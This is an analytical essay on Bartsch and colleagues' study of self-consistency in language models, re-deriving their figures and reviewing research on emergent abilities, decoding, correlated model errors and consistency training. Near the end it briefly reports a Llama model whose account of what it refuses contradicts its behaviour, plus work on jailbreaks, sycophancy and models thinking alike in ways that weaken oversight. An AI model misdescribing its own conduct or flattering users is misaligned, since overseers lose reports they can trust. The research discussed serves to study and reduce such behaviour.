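The four original entries in each row add up to between 95 and 101, so they are almost certainly rounded percentages. Where the total is well below 100, the missing share may be answers that the scoring program could not read.

In binary, gpt-4's consistency fell from 72 to 25 percent on four-number sequences and from 88 to 19 percent on two-number sequences. For gpt-3.5-turbo, it fell to 11 percent at both lengths. The falls are about as large by the main experiment's stricter measure, which also requires a correct rule and is shown in the first column of results.

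This is good evidence that capability matters, since the same trained models were tested in both bases. But it also shows that neither model had a general tendency to be self-consistent. Each model's consistency on a sequence depended on how well it could handle that sequence.

### Shorter sequences, and what stays the same

In decimal, shortening the sequences from four numbers to two raised gpt-4's consistency from 72 to 88 percent and lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's from 67 to 40 percent. The paper does not explain this difference. Having only two numbers may make it easier to find a rule that fits, because a simple arithmetic rule can pass through any two numbers, but may also leave more rules to choose between. gpt-4 found a fitting rule for 91 percent of the two-number sequences, up from 72 percent with four numbers. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share fell from 69 to 54 percent, so having fewer numbers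 did not help it find one. In binary, length made little difference to gpt-3.5-turbo, and gpt-4 did slightly worse with two numbers than with four.

The more capable model's advantage also depends on length. In decimal, gpt-4 led by 48 points on two-number sequences but by only 5 on four-number sequences. It was ahead in all four combinations of base and length, so the upward trend holds in these checks, at least for these two models.

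The decimal figures for gpt-3.5-turbo are also inconsistent with its average in the main experiment, which was 74.68 percent over lengths of two, three and four. If it scored 40 percent with two numbers and 67 percent with four, it would need 117 percent with three to reach that average. The setup must have changed somehow between the two experiments.

The instructions are one obvious possible explanation. The main prompt included a warning that a sequence might start at any position. The three new task prompts omit this warning, and those that ask for a rule include an instruction to assume that the first number is f(0), the rule's value at x = 0. For 7, 11, 15, this excludes both rules in the running example, since each gives 3 at x = 0. A model would have to write something like 4x + 7 instead. Other sequences remain ambiguous. For example, the sequence 1, 2 continues with 3 under x +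 1 and with 4 under 2^x. The prompts that ask for the next number don't mention f(0), so a model could reasonably interpret the two questions differently.

The paper does not specify which prompt produced the appendix results, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, changing the instructions did affect the consistency of gpt-3.5-turbo. Comparing the three new prompts with one another could not show this effect, because they all share the same change.

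Bartsch and colleagues claim in their abstract that models "tend to maintain self-consistency across a series of robustness checks", including changes of speaker and sequence length. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a change of length alone lowered consistency by 27 points. The abstract does not mention the change of base, which had the largest effect. In the body of the paper, they make a more defensible claim about bases, that finding a correct rule correlates very strongly with being consistent. The correlation across the eight rows of the table is about 0.98. Correctness and consistency therefore remain closely related when the base and length change, although the level of consistency does not stay the same.

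### Consistency among right and wrong answers

The table also makes it possible to ask how often a model agreed with itself once it had found a correct rule. The following figures are arithmetic from the appendix and do not appear in the paper:

| Model | Base | Length | Rule correct (%) | Consistent if correct | Consistent if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 10 | 4 | 72 | 70 of 72 (97%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
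| gpt-4 | 10 | 2 | 91 | 88 of 91 (97%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |
| gpt-4 | 2 | 4 | 27 | 23 of 27 (85%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| gpt-4 | 2 | 2 | 34 | 19 of 34 (56%) | 0 of 66 (0%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10 | 4 | 69 | 65 of 69 (94%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10 | 2 | 54 | 38 of 54 (70%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 4 | 13 | 11 of 13 (85%) | 0 of 84 (0%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 2 | 12 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 2 of 83 (2%) |

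The numbers before and after "of" are percentages of all pairs, and the counts of sequences are unknown. Because the original figures are rounded, the results for the smallest groups are very imprecise.

Total consistency C depends on three quantities:

C = F·a + (1 − F)·b

Here F is the share of rules that are correct, a is consistency when the rule is correct, and b is consistency when it is incorrect. Because b is close to zero in every row, C is roughly F·a and can't be much higher than F. Correctness and consistency are therefore almost guaranteed to correlate highly, unless a varies a lot.

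The table shows almost no cases where a model was wrong but consistent, meaning that its rule and its next number matched each other but didn't fit the sequence. This could happen if the model misread the sequence in the same way both times. In Cicek's study of research hypotheses, by contrast, ChatGPT often repeated the same wrong verdict. A likely reason is that a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, while a number sequence has many. Many of the failures here may also combine a wrong rule with a correct next number, since both models were better at continuing sequences than at finding their rules.

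In binary, gpt-4's total fell partly because it found fewer correct rules. On four-number sequences, this alone would have lowered the total from 72 to about 31 percent if gpt-4 had stayed as consistent as it was in decimal, both when right and when wrong. The actual figure was 25 percent, so lower accuracy accounts for most of the fall. On two-number sequences, the same calculation predicts about 33 percent, and the actual figure was 19. Here gpt-4 also disagreed with itself more often than in decimal when its rule was correct. The table does not show whether the separate next number was a valid continuation, so some of those disagreements may be mistakes in binary arithmetic rather than switches to another valid rule.

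Accuracy alone does not explain the 97 percent score in decimal, because a model that picked evenly between two valid continuations would be expected to score 50 percent. A fixed preference for one continuation could produce the same score, but a model choosing independently each time would need to favour that continuation about 98.5 percent of the time. In binary with two numbers, gpt-4's 56 percent is barely above the 50 percent expected from picking evenly.

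In the main experiment, gpt-4 was clearly more consistent than gpt-3.5-turbo. Among pairs with a correct rule, however, it was well ahead only on two-number sequences in decimal, by 97 to 70 percent. On four-number sequences, the models were within three points of each other in decimal and tied in binary. On two-number sequences in binary, gpt-4 was behind, by 56 to 75 percent, although gpt-3.5-turbo found so few correct rules there that its figure may rest on very few sequences. Most of gpt-4's advantage in total consistency therefore came from finding a correct rule more often.

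## Real property or product of the metric

Bartsch and colleagues called self-consistency "emergent" when the term was already in dispute. Wei and colleagues had reported in 2022 that dozens of abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from how researchers scored the answers. Their main example was arithmetic in GPT-3.

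### The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic

Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models. They report that in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes, three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters, while four- and five-digit problems needed 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, gives three-digit addition scores of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion.

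Other abilities were just as hard to foresee. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change they had proposed. Surprises like this interested safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

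### How smooth progress can look like a jump

A language model writes a number token by token, and benchmarks usually count the answer as right only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L. For L = 5:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p⁵) | Expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
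|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises nineteenfold. To someone who looks only at whole answers, a model with p at 0.5 seems unable to add, while one with p at 0.9 usually gets the sum right.

To connect p with size, Schaeffer and colleagues use scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. They write

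p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. As N grows, p climbs smoothly towards 1. For long answers, p^L stays close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. They concede that tokens are not really independent, but consider the approximation good enough to reproduce the published curves.

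Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a probability p = 0.3 of getting each token right gets about one five-token answer in 400 right. On a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

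They also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In a hand-made list of its emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of 39 metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 92 percent figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics, since most jumps will appear under common metrics whether or not the metrics cause them.

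A test on Google's LaMDA models avoids this problem, because only the metric changed. The tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade showed no jump under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest). Luck may also have played a part in the original reports. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, there are some 88,000 combinations to search for a jump. (The paper gives the total as about a million, which seems to be a slip.)

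Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, an abrupt "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. They got a similar jump from networks that classify handwritten characters by counting a success only when a network got several characters right in a row.

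The paper concludes only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it allows that language models may still have emergent ones. Schaeffer went further when speaking to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Token edit distance is a strange way to grade arithmetic because it ignores the size of the error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 is wrong by only one token but off by 7,000. They also object to a graph whose logarithmic axis makes a rise in accuracy from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look smooth.

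For many purposes, a sum with four correct digits out of five is of little use, so the jump in usable answers is real even if p rose smoothly. The p^L argument explains the jump, and anyone who had tracked p or the number of wrong tokens could have predicted it.

Wei and colleagues had considered part of this explanation. They warned that exact match might disguise gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the probability smaller models gave to the right answers rose steadily with scale while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought partial credit could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple choice grade also has a threshold. The dispute is therefore about whether any jumps remain under continuous metrics.

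Some of the evidence for such jumps is weak. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, which counts the runs of words that a translation shares with a reference text. BLEU gives partial credit, but it is also prone to jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word translation identical to its reference can score zero, because the usual version of BLEU also counts matching four-word runs.

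Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared each model's scores with its pre-training loss instead of its size. Pre-training loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better prediction means lower loss. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve of score against loss, so a small model and a large one with equal loss had about equal scores.

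On eight of the twelve datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold stayed where it was. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model can get without knowing anything by giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25:

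(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their result is good evidence for a threshold but not for a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. They also applied the continuous metrics only to the exam questions, not to the mathematics problems, which are closer to GPT-3's arithmetic.

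### The dispute since 2025

More recent experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Below a minimum size, none could add them. Above that size, the models formed two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful models grew smoothly with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

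Someone who trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds. Zhao and colleagues still saw the clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, so a strict metric did not cause them. They also found similar clusters on exam questions after resetting part of a small Qwen model with 80 different seeds and continuing its training.

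Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models from the open Pythia family during training. The models ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks included continuing a repeated pattern, where the answer is a single token, so p^L can't produce a jump. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next.

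At the same moment, the model learned new attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it uses to make a prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, and some small ones never did. These jumps happen during training, so they do not by themselves imply a jump from one model size to the next.

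According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared thousands of open models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. Individual models could still learn abruptly, because averaging over many models would smooth out jumps that happen at different points.

*Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Others think performance curves are the wrong evidence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that emergence is a capability of the whole network that arises from interactions among simple parts, and that debates about metrics and loss thresholds overlook this. Krakauer and colleagues, whose view Berti and colleagues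 largely adopt, ask for evidence of an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. The attention patterns found by Baherwani and colleagues are evidence of this kind for a few simple tasks, but nobody has offered comparable evidence for self-consistency.

### Consistency without a jump

The consistency scores of 67, 75 and 82 percent rise gradually and exclude davinci, the weakest model, so they show no sudden jump of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the choice of metric. Bartsch and colleagues claim only that consistency emerges without being trained for, and a gradual rise is compatible with that.

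The work on random seeds suggests some caution about the trend. Each OpenAI model comes from a single training run, and Bartsch and colleagues could average only over repeated tests of the finished model. If learning to find rules depends on luck, as learning to add long numbers does, a second gpt-3.5-turbo trained the same way might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends several checks before claiming emergence, such as using a continuous score, varying the prompts and removing the worked examples. Bartsch and colleagues varied the prompts, but they kept the worked examples and scored each pair of answers as either consistent or inconsistent.

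### Greedy decoding as a threshold

Greedy decoding adds another threshold. The multiple choice grade metric depends only on whether the correct option has the highest probability. A greedy consistency score likewise depends only on whether the most probable answers to the two prompts match, however small their margins over the alternatives.

Suppose that after 7, 11, 15 a model gives a probability of 0.6 to continuing by the rule 4x + 3 and 0.4 to continuing by (3x) | 3. Suppose also that it has the same probabilities when it has to state the rule. If it samples each answer independently, the chance of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities:

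p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ² = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

With greedy decoding, it agrees with itself every time.

The two prompts need not produce the same probabilities. If the model follows rule i with probability pᵢ when it gives the next number and qᵢ when it states the rule, the chance of agreement under sampling is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ. For two rules:

| Probability of 4x + 3 when giving the number | Probability of 4x + 3 when stating the rule | Agreement under sampling | Greedy answers |
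|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% | match |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 52% | match |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 50.2% | match |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 49.8% | differ |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 48% | differ |

Shifting an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 in one prompt turns a greedy match into a contradiction, although agreement under sampling hardly changes. Many such shifts across a set of sequences could substantially raise or lower the greedy score.

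The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how often the models' answers would agree under sampling. If each prompt has just two possible answers, sampled agreement is at least 50 percent on any sequence where the greedy answers match and at most 50 percent on any sequence where they differ. A greedy score of 82 percent is compatible with sampled agreement from 41 to 91 percent, and a score of 67 percent with agreement from about 33 to 83 percent. The ranges overlap enough that gpt-4 could, in principle, have been less consistent than text-davinci-003 under sampling. There is no particular reason to think it was, but Bartsch and colleagues could not check because they could obtain output probabilities for only one of their models.

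Greedy decoding also has the advantage that its score depends only on whether the model's most probable answer is the same for both prompts, not on how probable that answer is. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer, as the experiments with random numbers suggest. If it raised the probability of the favourite from 0.6 to 0.9 in both prompts, sampled agreement would rise from 52 to 82 percent, but the greedy score would not change.

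Greedy decoding is a sensible choice for comparing different models' top answers, but a score meant to predict how often users will see contradictions should use the same decoding as the product they use. Bartsch and colleagues warn that common sampling methods may pick one of the alternative answers.

### A stricter chance baseline

The same issue affects the random baseline of 8.5, 10 and 15 percent, which assumes that a model picks evenly among the valid answers. The probability that two independent picks agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. With k valid answers, this sum is lowest, at 1/k, when the model picks evenly, and any preference among the answers raises it. The baseline is therefore the easiest to beat among rules that use the same probabilities for both picks.

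The published figures are also hard to reconstruct. The natural calculation would multiply a model's accuracy on rules by its accuracy on next numbers, then divide by the number of valid answers per sequence. This gives the published figures only if the average number of valid answers is about 2.4 for text-davinci-003, 3.9 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 3.1 for gpt-4. But the models were answering the same kind of questions, so the calculation must have been different, and the paper does not give the formula.

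A stricter baseline would use how often, across all the sequences, the model's next numbers follow each type of rule and how often the model states each type. Multiplying the two frequencies for each type and adding the products gives the agreement expected if the model had these general preferences but chose its number and its rule independently. Researchers commonly correct for chance this way when measuring agreement between two human raters.

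The frequencies have to come from the whole set. On any single sequence, the two answers come from separate conversations, so they are independent draws. The sum p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ for that sequence is therefore the sampled agreement itself, and no model could exceed it by sampling.

Two imaginary models show the difference this makes. Every sequence has one arithmetic continuation and one bitwise continuation. Model A chooses the arithmetic one with probability 0.8 on every sequence. Model B always chooses the arithmetic one on half of the sequences and the bitwise one on the other half, and the rule it states always matches its choice.

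| Model | Baseline with even picking | Stricter baseline | Agreement under sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Both models beat the baseline that assumes a model picks each option equally often. Only B beats the stricter baseline, because its two answers change together from sequence to sequence. Under greedy decoding, A would choose the arithmetic continuation every time and score 100 percent, but its stricter baseline, calculated from those answers, would also be 100 percent.

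A general preference might account for much of gpt-4's result. If it chose independently each time, with a 90 percent preference for arithmetic rules, and every answer were valid, its choices would match 82 percent of the time, the same as its actual score. Bartsch and colleagues do not report how often each model used each type of rule, so it is unknown whether gpt-4's preferences were anything like this. They could find out from the saved answers, without output probabilities.

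Agreement that comes from a general preference is still self-consistency. A user who gets the same answer twice has no reason to care that the model always prefers arithmetic rules. But such a preference may not require much capability, so it would be weak evidence that consistency results from capability. Consistency above the stricter baseline would be better evidence.

None of these objections changes the observed scores. Under greedy decoding, the more capable models gave matching answers more often, with no sudden jump that a smoother metric could remove. The large gap between those scores and the published baseline is much less informative, because a stable preference for certain rules may account for most of it.

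## Where the agreement could come from

A stable preference for certain rules is only one possible reason why a model's answers match. There are three main explanations:

- The model settles on one answer. It computes a single rule that fits the sequence, so it has no alternative to switch to.
- The model has a stable default. It computes several valid answers, but the same one comes out on top in both conversations.
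- Training pushed the model's answers together, because some objective rewarded agreement or increased it as a side effect.

These can overlap, since a default may itself come from training.

### The probabilities behind the chosen answer

Greedy decoding shows only a model's most probable answer, so Bartsch and colleagues looked at output probabilities to find out whether the model had computed others. They could do this only for text-davinci-003, the one model in the comparison whose probabilities OpenAI made available.

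A model passes their test if a correct answer that it did not choose is still more probable than every incorrect answer:

P(c′ | S) > P(z | S) for every incorrect answer z

Here S is the sequence and c′ is the correct alternative. Suppose the model continues 7, 11, 15 with 19. It passes only if 15, the other correct answer, is more probable than 18, 20 and all other wrong numbers. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, so the model also failed if these included an incorrect answer but not the correct alternative.

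The test uses only the order of the probabilities because their sizes may be misleading after RLHF, which can push almost all the probability onto one answer. Bartsch and colleagues assume only that the model is more confident in an answer if it gives that answer a higher probability.

For next numbers, text-davinci-003 passed almost every time. For rules, the question was made multiple-choice so that a single token would identify the answer, and the best pass rate was only 0.3. The paper suggests that computing an alternative rule is much harder than computing an alternative number.

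If the model had settled on 19 and computed nothing else, 15 would have no advantage over 18 or 20. The result for next numbers is therefore evidence against a single settled answer, though not conclusive evidence. Some answers may rank highly just because they are common in the training text, which the authors say they cannot rule out. For rules, the model may well have settled on one answer most of the time.

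The model also assigned the alternatives very little probability. The median log probability was about −13.8 for correct answers that the model did not choose and −20.7 for incorrect ones. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion. A typical correct alternative was then about a thousand times as probable as a typical wrong answer, but one in a million is far from the "significant weight" that the paper's abstract describes. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce such an answer, although some correct alternatives may have been much more probable than the median. Both medians are almost exactly round powers of ten. This may be a coincidence, or the analysis may have replaced missing probabilities with fixed values.

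The listing experiment, in which the models left out more than half of the valid answers, adds a little to this. Recall rose quickly as the authors added worked examples, and they had to stop at ten because the prompt became too long, so the models could probably have listed more. For rules, listing may be easier than the probability test because a model can look for one rule after another as it writes the list. The lists therefore show that models can find alternatives when asked, but not that they compute them when they have to give only one answer.

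For next numbers, then, a stable default fits the evidence better than a single settled answer. For rules, the evidence is compatible with either.

### Whether another model would agree just as often

Despite the term "self-consistency", the agreement may have nothing to do with the individual model. If you ask one stranger to continue the sequence 7, 11, 15 and another to explain it, the first will probably say 19 and the second that the numbers go up by four. Their answers match because most people find the same pattern most natural.

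Researchers could test whether the same is true of language models by comparing how often a model's next number matches its own rule with how often it matches another model's rule. If the two rates are equal, the agreement comes from preferences that the models share. If the first is clearly higher, some of the agreement is specific to the model. The comparison should include only answers that fit the sequence, since a model that often gives wrong rules would lower the cross-model rate for an unrelated reason. Bartsch and colleagues had answers from three models but did not report the cross-model rate.

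Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison for grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) and found no advantage for a model's own judgments. Similar models matched one another better than dissimilar ones, but even within a single model the correlation never exceeded 0.25.

There is much more evidence that different models give the same answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, so the correct answer could not be what brought them together:

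| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random picks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60 | 33 |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42 | 13 |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after they controlled for shared features such as the company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

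Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how this agreement changes with capability. For each question, they multiplied the probabilities that two models gave to each option and added the products. This is the formula for agreement under sampling, with two models instead of two prompts. They then corrected the average for chance in the same way as Mancoridis and Hitzig. The agreement expected by chance is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, each of which spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 50 percent accuracy on questions with ten options, it is

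0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/9 ≈ 0.28

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

Both studies use baselines which assume that independent models would be equally likely to choose any wrong option. This makes them easy to beat, like the baseline for the number sequences, because they don't account for different models favouring the same wrong option, which is the kind of shared default at issue here. Agreement between different models also rises with capability, so gpt-4's lead in self-consistency may be partly due to capable models converging on the same options.

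Open-ended requests are closer to ambiguous sequences because they have many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such requests. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity among answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

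*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a needed baseline for these figures. It found that pairs of answers to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains beyond this baseline. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, because neither team has a usable set of human answers.

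Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the content of 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85 percent compared time to a river. Two of these responses picked at random would therefore both use the river about 72 percent of the time (0.85²), and they would usually come from different models. Other responses compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a weaver, so the models had alternatives but shared a strong default. The river is also an ancient human metaphor for time.

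Some differences between models remain. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models. If each model's answers were entirely unlike the others', all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable. On open-ended requests, W is therefore probably higher than B, but a large part of the agreement is shared between models. The difference between W and B is unknown for number sequences.

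### Narrower answers after post-training

Ordinary post-training might have made the answers agree more as a side effect, because it makes them less varied, and not only when the request is for a random number. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this by the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens that a model effectively chooses between. Post-training typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and at the beginning of an answer by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. A base model's branching factor also fell quickly if its answer began with a few words in the style of a post-trained model. This suggests that post-training partly brings out defaults that the base model already has.

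In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked output diversity through each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, an open family of models. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions all start from the same base model. Think was trained to reason at length using examples written by two other models. Instruct started from an early version of Think and was then trained on more varied examples. RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly, without first training on examples.

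| Version | Change from training on examples | Change from preference training | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks. The last change for RL-Zero is the difference from 100. Reinforcement learning alone removed little diversity, while learning from two teachers removed most of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter as much as the method.

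Some of the loss of diversity reflects higher accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56 percent of the time and Think 93 percent, so Think gave fewer wrong answers that could differ from one another. To separate out this effect, the researchers also measured diversity among correct answers only. Among these, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions and 38 percent on a programming test. Post-training can therefore narrow a model's answers more than its higher accuracy explains, but the amount depends on the task.

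Answers can become less varied without becoming more consistent. On questions about contested values, Think's answers were 78 percent less diverse than the base model's, but a program that checks texts for contradictions found that they still tended to contradict one another. They had become similar in wording and subject but not in the position they took.

Narrowing also affects each prompt separately, so it can raise or lower cross-context consistency. If the model favours the same option in both prompts, narrowing raises agreement under sampling. Suppose instead that the only options are 4x + 3 and (3x) | 3, and the base model favours the first in one prompt and the second in the other, each with a probability of 0.6. If post-training raises both probabilities to 0.9, agreement falls from 48 to 18 percent. Narrowing doesn't change greedy scores in either case, so it cannot alone explain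 the scores of 67 to 82 percent. The models must also have favoured the same option in both prompts, either from pre-training or because post-training changed which option they favoured.

### Training for agreement between prompts

Since Bartsch and colleagues raised the possibility that OpenAI had trained its models for cross-context consistency, researchers have published many ways of doing so.

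One training method teaches a model to ignore irrelevant changes to a prompt. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua and colleagues trained a model to reason the same way whether or not the prompt contained something that would bias it, such as a hint at a wrong answer. The method needs no correct answers, only a version of the prompt without the bias. Training against one type of bias also reduced eight others.

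In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan and colleagues applied the method to flattery and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared training the model to produce the same output with training it to have the same internal activations. Matching outputs protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

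The spread to other biases makes it harder to call any consistency "untrained". A developer might train a model only to resist flattery and still make it more consistent elsewhere. It is unknown whether the effect would reach as far as number sequences.

The method in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the number-sequence test. It has a model explain its behaviour in one conversation and act in another, and rewards the model when the explanation predicts the action. In effect, this implements the objective φ that scores answers to two prompts together. *Self-CTRL* also states that self-consistency "does not generally emerge from standard language model training", which directly contradicts Bartsch and colleagues.

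In their first experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each biased with its own probability of heads. For 40 of the coins, the training data contained only sequences of flips, not the probability. The model learned to flip these coins in roughly the right proportions but could not state them. The match between its stated probabilities and its own flips was measured by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than naming the average for every coin. R² was −0.23 before consistency training and 0.65 afterwards. It was 0.64 on ten further coins left out of the consistency training.

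In the second experiment, models described which requests they would refuse. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct claimed it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Another model tried to predict refusals from the explanations, and training the explanations raised its accuracy from 36 to 92 percent.

The low scores before training are evidence against consistency emerging in general. But both tasks differ from the number sequences in what the prompt contains. With 7, 11, 15, the model sees the same numbers in both conversations and can apply the same pattern twice. The coin's bias is not in either prompt, so the model has to recover it from what it learned in training. Consistency may emerge for patterns a model can see in the prompt but not for facts about its own behaviour.

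### Rewarding the majority answer

Other methods reward agreement among repeated answers to the same question. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each problem several times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 if it did not, so the training did not require knowing the correct answer.

A related reward falls as the answers spread out. It is the sum of p(y) log p(y) over all answers, where p(y) is the share of attempts that give the answer y. It is 0 when every attempt agrees and about −0.69 when the attempts split evenly between two answers. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to agreement across languages. Co-Rewarding, a method described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), adds agreement across related questions,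 so both reward a form of cross-context consistency.

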